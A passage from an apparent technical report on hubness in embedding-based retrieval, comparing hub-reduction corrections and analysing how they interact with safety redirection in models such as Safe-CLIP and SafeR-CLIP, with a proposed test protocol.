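Schnitzer and colleagues tested NICDM and counted mutual proximity on 30 data sets of text, images, music and biological measurements, with 38 to 6,000 items each. On average, the skewness of N₅ fell from 2.5 to 0.94 with NICDM and to 0.29 with mutual proximity. The share of neighbour relations that were mutual rose from 46% to about 70% with either. To check whether the new neighbours were also better ones, the researchers had each item's five nearest neighbours vote on its label. Five of the data sets show the range of results:

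| Data set | Skewness: before, NICDM, MP | Accuracy: before, NICDM, MP |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts about musicians | 14.63, 2.94, 1.79 | 26.6%, 53.0%, 50.8% |
| Newsgroup posts | 5.14, 1.32, 0.60 | 65.6%, 68.5%, 68.4% |
| Film reviews | 4.07, 1.22, 0.36 | 75.7%, 76.0%, 76.7% |
| Photographs, compared by colour | 1.45, 0.39, 0.31 | 65.2%, 72.0%, 70.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 1.25, 0.28, 0.13 | 97.7%, 97.8%, 97.5% |

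The doubling for the Twitter posts is exceptional, since most gains in strongly hubbed data were between 2 and 10 percentage points. Thirteen data sets had a skewness above 1.4, and these account for 34 of the 37 statistically significant changes in accuracy. All 37 were improvements. However, removing hubness does not always improve accuracy much. For the film reviews, mutual proximity removed nearly all the hubness, but accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

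The items that replace the hubs can be found again, but they are not always good matches. In nine data sets with strong hubness, 46% of the hubs' appearances were in the lists of items with a different label, and both corrections cut this share to about 35%. For the antihubs that returned to the lists, the share was 35% to 37%, compared with 28% for ordinary items.

Schnitzer and colleagues also tried the 30-point approximation on 11,229 songs from FM4 Soundpark, the Austrian music site. The biggest hub appeared in 70 recommendation lists, down from 242, and the share of songs in at least one list rose from 73% to 86%. Genre agreement between songs and their recommendations improved slightly, from 48.2% to 50.1%. For image search, they cite an earlier result by Jégou and colleagues in which the contextual measure reduced the most frequent image's appearances in top-ten lists from 1,062 to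 54.

Feldbauer and Flexer made a more rigorous comparison of twelve methods on 50 data sets, choosing settings such as k on data separate from the final test data. Local scaling, NICDM and counted mutual proximity were all significantly more accurate than uncorrected straight-line distances, and did not differ significantly from one another. Only local scaling also significantly outperformed uncorrected cosine distance, the measure CLIP uses. As in the earlier study, accuracy barely improved on data with little hubness, and clear improvements began at a skewness of roughly 1.2.

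The comparison also shows that lower skewness does not guarantee better classification. Shared nearest neighbours, which scores two points by how many neighbours they share, reduced hubness but often made classification worse. Flexer and Schnitzer had already found that, on six data sets with strong hubness, the method lowered skewness on all six but also lowered accuracy on three, while local scaling and mutual proximity raised accuracy on all six. Shared nearest neighbours probably loses accuracy because it uses only ranks and discards the distances.

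The most recent comparison, by Salvy and colleagues, covers 17 pairs of encoder and data set, 16 of them with images. They also brought back the iterated version of NICDM, which repeats the rescaling until every point has almost the same average distance to its neighbours. Schnitzer and colleagues had left it out because it seemed to add little for the extra computation.

| Correction | Top 1% relative to average | Antihubs |
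|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20% |
| Mutual proximity, Gaussian | 4.5 | 8% |
| Local scaling | 4.1 | 5% |
| NICDM | 3.1 | 3% |
| Iterated NICDM | 1.7 | 0% |

The iterated version was best in all 17 cases. Mutual proximity did worse than local scaling here, although the counted version removed more hubness than NICDM in the 2012 tests. The normal curve may fit these distances badly. The table reports only hubness, so it does not show which correction returns the most relevant neighbours.

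### When short lists got worse

Correcting for hubs can improve long lists of nearest neighbours but make short ones worse. In *Are we describing the same sound?*, Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied 150 words that listeners had used to describe piano performances. Two groups of musicians sorted the words by meaning into piles of about six to eight. The researchers combined the piles with data on which words described the same performance, then checked how well the nearest neighbours in several text-embedding models matched the result.

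They then applied an approximate version of mutual proximity with a neighbourhood of eight. Skewness fell in all four models they corrected, for example from 1.12 to 0.58 in an OpenAI model. The match with the musicians' judgement improved by about 20% for lists of about eight words but got worse for shorter lists.

The evidence is limited because the set of words is small. The piles also do not rank the words within them, so they are a poor guide to which word should come first. But the risk matters for zero-shot classification, which uses only the top result. A correction tuned on lists of ten results could reduce the number of hubs on a page of search results and still cause a classifier to mislabel more images.

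### What would happen to a collapsed group

Nobody appears to have tried either correction on a redirected model, so the effects below are inferences from the formulas. Suppose, as before, that redirection has collapsed 500 unsafe images in a gallery of 10,000 onto one point, and that the queries are ordinary photographs from the same gallery.

Local scaling with k = 10 sets each image's scale to the distance to its tenth neighbour. For a collapsed image, that neighbour is another collapsed image, so the scale shrinks toward zero. Suppose it is 0.01, compared with 0.8 for a typical photograph, and the collapsed group is 0.5 away from the query and closer than any other image. The query's scale is then 0.5, because its tenth neighbour belongs to the group.

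| Candidate | Distance from query | Candidate's scale | d² / (σ_x σ_y) | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed image | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary photograph | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

The ordinary photograph now ranks first. It would rank below the collapsed images only if it were about 4.5 away from the query, but vectors of length one are never more than 2 apart. All 500 collapsed images therefore drop from the top of the list to the bottom, behind every photograph with a typical scale.

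This stops the group from crowding out other results, but searches from ordinary photographs no longer return any of the 500 images. If the target was the position of a real safe photograph, that photograph has the same tiny scale and also disappears from the results, as do any harmless pictures that a filter flagged by mistake.

Skewness and the antihub share could again fail to reveal the problem, because the collapsed images still fill one another's nearest-neighbor lists. Detecting it would require counting how often these images appear in the lists of images outside the group.

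The effect depends on the size of the group relative to k. With k = 10, each image in a group of six has only five others at the same point, so its tenth neighbour is an ordinary photograph and local scaling hardly changes its distances. NICDM averages the distances to all ten neighbours. Half of these are zero, so the scale halves and distances to the group grow by about 41%. In a group of ten they grow about threefold, and in a group of eleven or more the scale falls to zero under both methods. If each unsafe image had its own target, as in Safe-CLIP, it would at worst land on its safe counterpart, and NICDM would then increase distances by only about 5%. Setting k to 500 or more would restore the large group's scale under local scaling, but 500 neighbours are 5% of the gallery, which is no longer very local. Feldbauer and Flexer tested k only up to 50.

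Counted mutual proximity would behave quite differently. Suppose again that the group is the closest thing to the query. When the query is compared with one collapsed image, the other 499 don't count as farther away. They don't count when the query is compared with an ordinary photograph beyond the group either, because they are closer to the query than that photograph is. Since they are excluded in both cases, the collapse itself doesn't lower the group's rank. The group loses rank only if many ordinary photographs are closer to it than the query is, as with any other hub. If it stays in first place, its 500 images have equal scores and still fill the whole list.

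The Gaussian shortcut does penalise the collapse. Suppose distances between ordinary photographs average 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the query is 1.0 from the group. If the group were a single image, practically all other images would be farther from it than the query is, and its factor in the product would be almost 1. With 499 others at distance zero from each image in the group, that image's mean distance falls to 1.14 and the standard deviation rises to 0.27, so its factor drops to 0.70. An ordinary photograph 1.05 from the query has a mutual proximity of 0.98 and ranks above all 500. A team that chose the shortcut for speed could therefore remove the group from its results unintentionally.

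The most similar published experiment supports the idea that rescaling separates a dense group from its surroundings. Schnitzer and colleagues placed a tight cluster of points inside a loose one. After they applied mutual proximity, the share of points whose nearest neighbour was in their own cluster rose from 96.4% to 100%. The tight cluster had not collapsed, so the experiment does not test that extreme case.

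The code of kiez, a Python package for reducing hubness, does not check for a scale of zero, so local scaling between two fully collapsed images divides zero by zero, which is undefined. Its fast version of mutual proximity estimates the mean and standard deviation only from each point's listed neighbours. For a nearly collapsed image, these neighbours all belong to the collapsed group, so the method would push the group away much as local scaling does. The package also rescales only the candidates that a search has already found. If a search fetches 100 candidates and all of them belong to the collapsed group, the correction can change their order but cannot add an ordinary photograph to the list.

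## Corrections for text-image search, and how they could undo redirection

Unlike local scaling and mutual proximity, corrections for text-to-image search have to handle queries that are separate from the gallery and not known in advance. They therefore use a querybank, a stored sample of queries, to estimate which images are hubs. Each image gets a penalty based on how close it is to the stored queries, and the search ranks images by similarity minus penalty.

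This can conflict with redirection, which is meant to make unsafe images hard to find. Hub corrections raise the images that searches rarely find.

### CSLS

Cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS, comes from research on translating words by comparing embeddings. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, define it as

CSLS(q, g) = 2 cos(q, g) − r(q) − r(g)

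Here r(q) is the mean similarity between the query q and its K nearest gallery items, and r(g) is the mean similarity between the gallery item g and its K nearest queries. An item close to many queries has a high r(g), which lowers its rank. *Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out that r(q) is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out of a search doesn't change the ranking.

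For example, suppose a query has a similarity of 0.60 to a hub and 0.55 to the right image:

| Image | Similarity to the query | r(g) | Score without r(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2 × 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.70 |
| Right image | 0.55 | 0.35 | 2 × 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.75 |

The right image now ranks first because it is much more similar to this query than to most others, even though the hub is still more similar to the query than the right image is.

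Conneau and colleagues tested CSLS on six language pairs in both directions, with 200,000 candidate words. The share of words translated correctly on the first attempt rose in all twelve tests, by 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points. The gain was larger for whole sentences, where the Italian-to-English share rose from 53.5% to 69.5%. Results were practically the same for K = 5, 10 and 50, so CSLS needs little tuning.

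### Inverted softmax and the querybank

Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, reversed the usual way of turning similarities into probabilities. An ordinary softmax divides a candidate's score by the total over all candidates. The inverted softmax divides it by the total over the queries b in the bank:

IS(q, g) = e^(β cos(q, g)) / Σ_b e^(β cos(b, g))

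The score estimates how likely the candidate is to lead back to this query rather than another. For a hub, many terms in the sum are large, so its score is low. The number β sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the score.

Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

cos(q, g) − (1/β) log Σ_b e^(β cos(b, g))

which produces the same ranking. The inverted softmax therefore also subtracts a fixed penalty from each image's similarity, but the penalty depends on the whole bank instead of the K nearest queries.

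*Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* treats both methods as forms of one procedure and adds a selective version, the dynamic inverted softmax. This version first lists every gallery item that is the top result for at least one bank query. It then applies the inverted softmax to a new query only if that query's top result is on the list. In a test on the MSR-VTT videos, the top result was correct in 17.3% of searches with a bank of 60,000 training captions, 17.5% with a bank of the test captions, and 14.9% without correction. A search engine therefore does not need its users' queries in advance, provided that the bank resembles them.

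### Equal shares for every image

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, proved that the inverted softmax gives every gallery item the same total score over the bank. Their own method, Sinkhorn normalisation, also gives every query the same total. For m queries and n images, it finds a table

π_ij = u_i · e^(cos(q_i, g_j)/τ) · v_j

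in which each row adds up to 1/m and each column to 1/n. The temperature τ plays the role of 1/β. The algorithm alternately rescales the rows and the columns until both sets of totals are right.

Suppose one query has exponentiated similarities of 4 to image A and 3 to image B, and a second query has 4 and 1. Both choose A. The inverted softmax divides each image's column by its total, which gives 0.50 and 0.75 for the first query and 0.50 and 0.25 for the second, so the first query now chooses B. Sinkhorn normalisation continues by rescaling the rows and columns in turn until the values settle. With each row scaled to add up to one, they are 0.37 and 0.63 for the first query and the reverse for the second.

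For a new query, the search ranks images by cos(q, g_j) + τ log v_j, so v_j sets each image's penalty. Pan and colleagues found that the method works poorly if the bank queries do not match the gallery. Their dual-bank version therefore adds a stored sample of images, usually from the training set, to the gallery when calculating the penalties. Bank queries about subjects missing from the gallery then have other images to match. *Balance Act* (2023) had already combined a query bank with a bank of gallery items, but Pan and colleagues found its version of the inverted softmax hardly better than the original.

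| Correction | What a search must store | Correct first results, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CSLS | One mean per gallery item | 22.1% → 29.3% (English to Esperanto words) |
| Inverted softmax | One sum per gallery item | 36.9% → 41.7% (English to Italian words) |
| Dynamic inverted softmax | One sum per item and the list of top results | 14.9% → 17.0% (MSR-VTT videos, 5,000 bank queries) |
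| Dual-bank Sinkhorn | One value of v per gallery item | 58.8% → 67.1% (Flickr30K photographs, CLIP) |

The system must also keep the bank to calculate penalties for new images. Storing every similarity between 5,000 bank queries and a million images would take 20 gigabytes at four bytes each, but storing only the sum for each image would take four megabytes. Sinkhorn normalisation is harder to keep up to date because all images share the same total, so a new image can change every other image's penalty.

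The gains in the table come from different tasks and models, but *MINER* compares several corrections on the same searches for small objects in cluttered photographs. CSLS raised the share of correct first results from 48.7% to 51.5% on one collection and from 49.0% to 51.8% on another. Sinkhorn normalisation reached 50.7% and 52.7%, but its results varied by up to eight points with the temperature. The dynamic inverted softmax failed at its standard setting of β = 20, which suits a wider range of similarities than these encoders produce. CSLS gained almost as much with a separate querybank (2.65 points) as with the test queries (2.80 points).

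Nearest-neighbour normalisation, which came close to CSLS in the same comparison, also subtracts an image's average similarity to its nearest reference queries. *Unified Multi-Dataset Training for TBPS* (2026) uses this method to find people in photographs from written descriptions, but takes the reference queries from the test set, which a live search engine could not do.

A gain on one collection may not carry over to others. *Fusion Embedding* (2026), which presents a model for text, images, video and audio, reports that the dynamic inverted softmax raised top-ten recall on a set of sound recordings from 75.1% to 76.8%. The same setting made results worse elsewhere, so the developers left the correction off by default.

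The tests may also overstate the benefit of giving every image an equal share of queries. Each photograph in Flickr30K and COCO has five captions, so equal shares are correct there. In ordinary use, some photographs suit far more queries than others, and a safety team wants unsafe photographs to get none.

### How a correction could bring back an unsafe image

None of these experiments used a redirected model, so the examples below are inferred from the formulas and use invented similarity scores. Suppose redirection moves a query about a stabbing close to a photograph of people cooking, but the gallery still contains a photograph of a stabbing.

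| Image | Similarity to the query | r(g) | CSLS score without r(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe photograph | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Unsafe photograph | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

Without correction, the search returns the safe photograph. That photograph has a high r(g) because many other redirected queries lie near it, while few queries remain near the unsafe one. CSLS treats the safe photograph as a hub, lowers its score more than the unsafe one's, and ranks the unsafe photograph first.

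The reversal happens whenever the difference between the two means is more than twice the difference between the two similarities. Here the similarities differ by 0.08, so a difference of more than 0.16 between the means is enough.

Narrow leads like this could be common. For 32.3% of unsafe captions in the ViSU test, Safe-CLIP ranked the unsafe counterpart in the top ten but not first, so a correction might need to raise it only a few places.

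If the designer wants a fixed safe response, a hub that serves only redirected queries may be intended. A correction that makes this hub appear in fewer results then makes the system less safe. A measure of hubness doesn't distinguish intended hubs from unwanted ones, so skewness could improve after correction while unsafe results increase.

The conflict disappears if the gallery contains no unsafe images. The correction can then only replace an overused safe photograph with another safe one, which may fit the query better. A team that cannot remove unsafe images permanently could filter them out of the candidates before applying the correction, though this again depends on how well the filter works.

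### Why the choice of querybank matters

The penalties depend on which queries are in the bank and which model embedded them. In the next table, the similarities are still 0.60 and 0.52, as in the example, and K is ten. Only the bank changes.

| Queries in the bank | r(g), safe photograph | r(g), unsafe photograph | Scores, safe and unsafe | First result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe queries | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80, 0.74 | Safe |
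| Safe queries, all far from the unsafe photograph | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80, 0.84 | Unsafe |
| Safe queries and redirected ones scattered around the safe photograph | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.65, 0.74 | Unsafe |
| Safe queries and at least ten redirected ones on a single point | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60, 0.52 | Safe |
| Safe queries and unsafe ones embedded by the original text encoder | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80, 0.44 | Safe |

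When the bank contains only safe queries, a hub retrieved only for redirected queries is not penalised for its popularity. Adding redirected queries to the bank penalises the hub. However, a bank of safe queries can still produce an unsafe result. In the second row, the unsafe photograph ranks first because no safe query lies near it, so its penalty is very small.

The fourth row shows that a complete collapse can keep the correction from undoing redirection. If all the unsafe queries land on one point, they are as similar to the unsafe photograph as the new query is, so the photograph's mean rises too. As long as no other bank queries are closer, each photograph's corrected score equals its original similarity and the order stays the same. The correction is more likely to undo redirection when queries crowd around a safe photograph but each is still more similar to its own unsafe image than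 the other queries are. Safe-CLIP's results suggest that its redirection is incomplete in this way.

The last row could be useful if a method retrains only the text encoder. The unsafe images have not moved, so the original encoder still places unsafe queries near them. A bank of these old query embeddings would therefore give the unsafe images large penalties and reinforce redirection. If the image encoder has also changed, the old query embeddings may no longer lie near the unsafe images.

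A few redirected queries can change the result. CSLS uses only the ten nearest queries, so ten redirected queries could determine a photograph's mean however large the bank is. The inverted softmax uses all of them, but queries close to the photograph dominate the sum. Suppose β is 20 and a bank has 5,000 safe queries, each with similarity 0.20 to both photographs. Adding seven redirected queries with similarity 0.60 to the safe photograph and 0.30 to the unsafe one would put the unsafe photograph first.

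The dynamic version protects redirection better. With a bank of safe queries, it leaves the ranking unchanged unless the safe photograph is the top result for at least one of them. A photograph used only for redirected queries therefore does not trigger the correction. But an ordinary photograph may be the top result for its own caption, and if that caption is in the bank, the search would apply the inverted softmax.

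Experiments on ordinary models confirm that an unsuitable bank can make search less accurate. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* compares four banks of 5,000 queries on MSR-VTT. Without correction, the top result was correct in 14.9% of searches.

| Source of the bank | CSLS | Inverted softmax | Dynamic inverted softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT captions | 16.8% | 17.1% | 17.0% |
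| Captions of similar videos | 16.5% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| Descriptions of film scenes | 13.4% | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| MSR-VTT captions chosen to retrieve few videos | 14.4% | 12.3% | 14.9% |

The film descriptions retrieved only a small part of the gallery, so they gave little information about which videos were hubs. The last row supports this explanation, because its captions come from the right collection but also retrieve few videos. A bank of only safe queries would likewise give little information about which unsafe images are hubs, because few of those images would be the best match for any query.

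### Corrections miss hubs on a single subject

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the dynamic inverted softmax stops the hubs they had made for ImageBind. Their querybank contained typical queries. The table shows how often the added image came first:

| Type of hub | Searches counted | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all subjects | All captions | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| For a group of captions with similar meanings | Captions in the group | 100.0% | 95.3% |
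| For captions that share a word | Captions with the word | 28.6% | 22.9% |

After Zhang and colleagues added a universal hub, the correction almost completely restored ordinary search, raising the share of searches that ranked the correct photograph first from 10.9% to 49.7%. But hubs made for a single subject still dominated searches on that subject. Zhang and colleagues explain that the queries these hubs target differ from the typical queries in the bank, so the hubs receive too small a penalty.

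A safe photograph that attracts only redirected queries would be a similar kind of hub. The result suggests that a standard bank would often leave it in place, which would help a designer who wants a fixed safe response. It also suggests that the correction would miss an unwanted hub among redirected queries. But Zhang and colleagues placed their hubs as close as possible to the queries they targeted, and an ordinary photograph with a smaller lead in similarity over other images might be easier to displace. They did not test CSLS or Sinkhorn normalisation on hubs of this kind.

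The penalties are also hard to keep up to date. Zhang and colleagues note that a representative bank might need millions of queries, and that a new image has no penalty until the next update. Redirection is another reason to update, since retraining either encoder changes the similarities used to compute the penalties. With a much faster correction that used only the bank queries nearest to each image, a universal hub still reached the top ten in 45.2% of searches, compared with 12.2% with the full method.

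### Reducing hubs without a querybank

Centring needs only the average query, μ, which it subtracts from every query. This changes an image's score from g · x to g · x − g · μ, so the penalty is the image's similarity to the average query. The penalty mainly affects images that are close to queries of every kind, and hardly affects a hub for a minority of queries. For example, if 500 of 10,000 queries move from a similarity of 0.20 with a photograph to one of 0.60, the photograph's average similarity rises by only 0.02. Centring should therefore seldom undo redirection, but *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* reports that it was not effective for ordinary text-to-image or text-to-video search either.

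Other methods change the model itself. *TowerBridge* changed the weights of 21 CLIP models, which reduced hubness in every one. The correct result's average lead over the highest-scoring wrong result also increased, so the change did more than even out how often each item appears in search results.

Lin and colleagues trained NeighborRetr, their text–video search model, with three additional losses. The first gives more weight to examples in crowded regions. The second compares each query with its nearest gallery items and favours those with a high value of

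cos(q, g) − C(g)

where C(g) is the item's average similarity to a large stored sample of queries. This is meant to keep hubs that suit the query and push away those that do not. The third loss moves the model toward retrieving every item equally often.

Adding the third loss to the first reduced the share of antihubs from 63% to 32%, but reduced hubs' share of the places in the result lists only from 83% to 76%. Adding the second loss instead reduced the antihub share less, to 45%, but the hubs' share more, to 62%. Getting antihubs into the results and limiting hubs are thus partly separate tasks. On a redirected model, the third loss would have the same problem as Sinkhorn normalisation, because it would make unsafe images easier to find unless the training left them out.

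### Preventing hubs when choosing targets

A redirection method could avoid creating hubs in the first place by limiting the target load. In the earlier example, SafeR-CLIP's nearest-caption rule sent captions about a child with a gun, a knife and broken glass to the same safe caption, about a child at a table with food. The alternatives were a cake on a table and a man on a bench. These are the best assignments under different caps:

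| Maximum load | Assignment | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | All three to the child with food | 0.78 |
| 2 | Gun and knife to the child with food, glass to the cake | 0.74 |
| 1 | Knife to the child with food, glass to the cake, gun to the man on a bench | 0.61 |

A cap of two reduces similarity only slightly, while a cap of one brings back the kind of mismatch that SafeR-CLIP was designed to avoid. A moderate cap therefore seems better, although nobody appears to have tested one in training.

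A cap must also be high enough for every input to get a target. Pan and colleagues found the equivalent problem in search when they matched captions with photographs one to one. Flickr30K has more captions than photographs, so some captions received no match, and only 16.2% of searches were correct at rank 1, compared with 69.3% for Sinkhorn normalisation. DIET already uses optimal transport to spread its inputs, but its final choice of one target per image can still be uneven, so a strict cap would have to apply to that choice.

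Targets should be spread out as well as capped in load, because inputs with different targets can still return the same photographs if those targets lie close together. A team can check this before training by finding the ten photographs nearest to each target and, for each photograph, adding up the loads of all the targets that share it.

A third option is to avoid central targets by redirecting each unsafe caption to the safe caption with the highest CSLS score, instead of the most similar one, using the unsafe captions as queries. This applies the hub correction to the choice of targets rather than to the search results. It cannot bring back unsafe content because every candidate is safe. Conneau and colleagues similarly used CSLS to choose word pairs for further training, and kept only pairs in which each word was the other's nearest neighbour. This gave them fewer but more accurate pairs.

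However, CSLS would not replace a cap. In the example with the child, all three unsafe captions would keep their original target because its lead in similarity is larger than the penalty. Keeping only mutual nearest neighbours would limit each target to one caption, but would leave two of the three captions without a target.

Prevention does not require a sample of users' queries and leaves the search unchanged. But it cannot remove the hubs that CLIP had before redirection, and a trained model may not map its inputs exactly to their targets. A search system might therefore still need a correction. The correction would be safest if it ranked only images that had already passed a safety filter.

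## How to test a redirected model for hubs

Most of the materials for a direct test are already public, and the first step requires no training. The main exceptions are the unsafe images, which the researchers withhold, and the control model fine-tuned only on safe data, which a team would probably have to train itself.

### What is available

Poppi and colleagues have published the weights of four Safe-CLIP models and their training script. The SafeR-CLIP weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and load in place of ordinary CLIP weights. Their licence allows only non-commercial use, as does the Safe-CLIP licence given in Hugging Face's *Model Card*.

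The data is harder to get. Poppi and colleagues give the ViSU captions to verified researchers on request. They withhold the unsafe images but release the seeds and instructions to regenerate them. For NSFWCaps, the safe photographs and captions are public, and Yousaf and colleagues say they will release the unsafe captions but not the unsafe images. ShieldCLIP's developers promise to release its code and weights and to give controlled access to its data set, ViSUv2.

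The scikit-hubness package by Feldbauer and colleagues implements both the measures and the corrections. It dates from 2019, but the basic count can be done without it in a few lines of code that sort each query's similarities and tally how often each item appears in the top k.

### Counting target loads first

The first step is to count the target loads under SafeR-CLIP's nearest-caption rule. Comparing 159,000 unsafe training captions with as many safe ones takes about 25 billion similarities, which a modern graphics card can compute in minutes. The procedure has four steps:

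1. Embed all the safe and unsafe captions with the original CLIP text encoder.
2. For each unsafe caption, record the two most similar safe captions and both similarities.
3. If identical safe captions tie for first place, record which copy the training code picks, because that copy's photograph also becomes a target.
4. Count the load on each safe caption and each photograph.

The results to report are the highest load, the share of unsafe captions assigned to their own safe originals, and the share assigned to the most heavily loaded 1% of safe captions. If each unsafe caption were assigned to a random safe caption, that 1% would receive about 4.4% of the unsafe captions.

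The recorded similarities show how much a cap on the load would reduce the similarity between harmful captions and their safe targets. In the gun example, *SafeR CLIP Presentation AAAI 2026* (2026) gives a cosine of 0.67 with the nearest safe caption and 0.46 with the paired one. If the second-nearest safe caption had a cosine of 0.65, moving the gun caption there would lower the similarity by only 0.02.

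If some captions carry heavy loads, repeating the test with ordinary safe captions as queries would show whether the heavily loaded ones attract everything or only unsafe content. Repeating it with a different text encoder would show whether the loads depend on CLIP. Yousaf and colleagues tried JINA-CLIP for the matching and lost only 1.2 points of zero-shot accuracy, so switching encoders would be a practical remedy if it spread the loads more evenly.

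If no target has a load above about ten, a single overused target cannot have caused a large hub in SafeR-CLIP, although targets that lie close together could still share photographs. Heavy loads would show only that a hub is possible, because the trained model may not move harmful concepts all the way to their targets.

### The models to compare

The published weights can be used for a quick pilot but not for the main comparison, because their training settings differ. Poppi and colleagues trained Safe-CLIP with ten times the learning rate used for SafeR-CLIP and a batch size of 128 instead of 48. The main experiment should train every model with the same settings, as Yousaf and colleagues did.

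| Model | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | Hubs that existed before any change |
| CLIP fine-tuned on safe data only | Hubs caused by fine-tuning without redirection |
| Safe-CLIP | The effect of paired targets |
| SafeR-CLIP | The effect of targets chosen by similarity |
| Versions with 1, 10 and 100 targets | The effect of sharing targets |
| Version with one target per input | Redirection without deliberate sharing |

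The safe-only model is the most important control, because a hub that appears in it as well is not evidence against redirection.

The versions with different numbers of targets should use only the cosine loss for redirection, without Safe-CLIP's contrastive redirection loss, and keep the usual preservation losses. Suppose all 48 unsafe captions in a batch have the same target photograph. The contrastive loss then treats that photograph as each caption's one right answer and also as its 47 wrong ones. Half of the loss is constant, and the other half only makes the captions equally similar to the photograph, so the loss doesn't pull them toward it.

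The distance between an input and its target also complicates the test, because a distant target can do damage even if only one input is redirected to it. One solution is to divide the unsafe captions by meaning into 100 groups of equal size and pick 100 safe captions at random, each with its photograph, as targets. The 100-target version randomly assigns a different target to each group. The 10-target version uses ten of these targets, each for ten groups, and the 1-target version uses a single target for all groups. Averaged over many random draws, the similarity between inputs and targets before redirection is the same in all three versions, so differences in hubness can be attributed to inputs sharing targets.

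The version with one target per input should use ViSU's paired targets rather than random ones. If the targets were random, the encoder could not infer the right target for a new unsafe caption from its text. It would tend to send such captions towards the mean of all the targets, because that direction has the highest average cosine to them, and this would create a shared target by accident. A second 100-target version, which sends each group of unsafe captions to the safe caption nearest the group's centre, would be a fairer comparison for the paired version because its targets are also close in meaning to the unsafe captions.

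A first round could retrain only the text encoder on captions, so it would need no unsafe images and the photographs would keep their original embeddings. A second round would retrain both encoders to test whether redirected images appear in the results of ordinary searches.

### Which queries, against which images

The ViSU test set has 5,000 safe captions and 5,000 unsafe ones, each with an image. Counts at k = 1 and k = 10 should be kept separate for four combinations:

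| Queries | Gallery | What the combination detects |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe photographs | Damage to ordinary search |
| Safe | Safe and unsafe images | Redirected images that intrude on ordinary searches |
| Unsafe | Safe photographs | Redirected queries that crowd around a few photographs |
| Unsafe | Safe and unsafe images | Unsafe results that survive redirection |

Pooling the queries could hide a hub that attracts only one kind of query. A gallery that mixes safe and unsafe images can also hide crowding, because many unsafe captions still retrieve their own unsafe images under Safe-CLIP. Removing the unsafe images shows which safe photographs those captions would retrieve instead.

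Testers should first check whether the "unsafe" captions are actually unsafe. Poppi and colleagues found that 17.2% of the generated captions and 39.3% of the generated images in ViSUv2 were safe. Testers should use the harmless captions as a separate group of queries. If these crowd together as well, redirection has affected safe content that resembles the unsafe examples.

If a hub appears after both encoders have changed, replacing one of them with its original version can show which change caused it. This works for Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP because their losses train each new encoder to match the original version of the other. The hub comes from queries that moved if it appears with the new text encoder and the original image encoder, and from images that moved if it appears only with the new image encoder.

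Each count should be made twice, once per image and once per group of nearly identical embeddings, because a collapsed group's appearances can be spread across hundreds of images. The similarity threshold for grouping can be set using the original CLIP's embeddings, high enough that almost every photograph is in a group by itself.

Measuring whether safe captions have moved relative to one another is an additional check that takes little compute. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the distances between every pair of 400 harmless prompts before and after safety training. It found substantial changes with DES, a method that is supposed to leave safe prompts in place. But this check cannot replace the counts, because if training rotated all the text embeddings together, the distances would stay the same while the search results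 changed.

### Predicted classes and groups of people

For zero-shot classification, the team should count the predicted labels on the 11 data sets that Yousaf and colleagues used, and compare each redirected model with both the original CLIP and the safe-only control. The baseline is the Gini coefficient of the true labels, which is the score a perfect classifier would get. In Sato and colleagues' tests on Caltech101, the baseline was 0.402, so CLIPRefine's scores of 0.416 to 0.427 were no cause for concern, whereas strong linear correction reached 0.595. The team should also report the share of new errors that go to the most common wrong label.

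The test for groups of people needs photographs with group annotations and three kinds of query: ordinary searches that name a group, neutral searches such as "a doctor", and slurs. ViSUv2's 28 categories of harm include slurs and discrimination, which ViSU's 20 categories do not name. For each group, the test should count how many appearances fit the search and how many photographs never appear, because either count can get worse without the group's total appearances falling.

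### What each hypothesis predicts

The main measure could be the highest count for any image or group of near-duplicates, divided by the highest count in the safe-only control for the same queries and gallery. The thresholds below are suggestions, and a team should set its own before looking at the results.

| Hypothesis | Unsafe queries | Safe queries | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new hubs | Ratio below 1.5 | Ratio below 1.5 | A ratio clearly above 1.5 for either kind of query |
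| Hubs that affect only redirected queries | Ratio above 2 | Ratio below 1.5, with no loss of recall due to hubs | No increase for unsafe queries, or a clear increase for safe ones |
| Hubs that also harm safe queries | Ratio above 2 | Ratio above 2, with correct results displaced by the new hubs | No increase for safe queries, or an increase without displaced results |

The last hypothesis needs evidence of harm as well as a higher count. The team should find the safe queries that lost their correct first result and check how many now return a new hub. If few do, the damage has another cause, such as general forgetting.

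Comparing the versions with different numbers of targets tests whether hubs form because many unsafe queries share a target. Suppose training moves the queries to their targets and no photograph is retrieved for more than one target. With 5,000 unsafe queries and k = 10, the most frequently retrieved photograph should then appear in about 5,000 result lists with one target, 500 with ten and 50 with a hundred. In a gallery of 5,000 safe photographs, the average photograph appears in 10. If the highest count hardly changes between the three versions, shared targets are not the main cause, and a general shift in the embeddings becomes a more likely explanation.

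When each unsafe caption has its own target, the paired safe captions are another benchmark, because perfect redirection would give each unsafe caption the same neighbour list as its safe pair. If the unsafe captions produce a much higher maximum than the safe ones, they have crowded together despite their separate targets.

### Avoiding false conclusions

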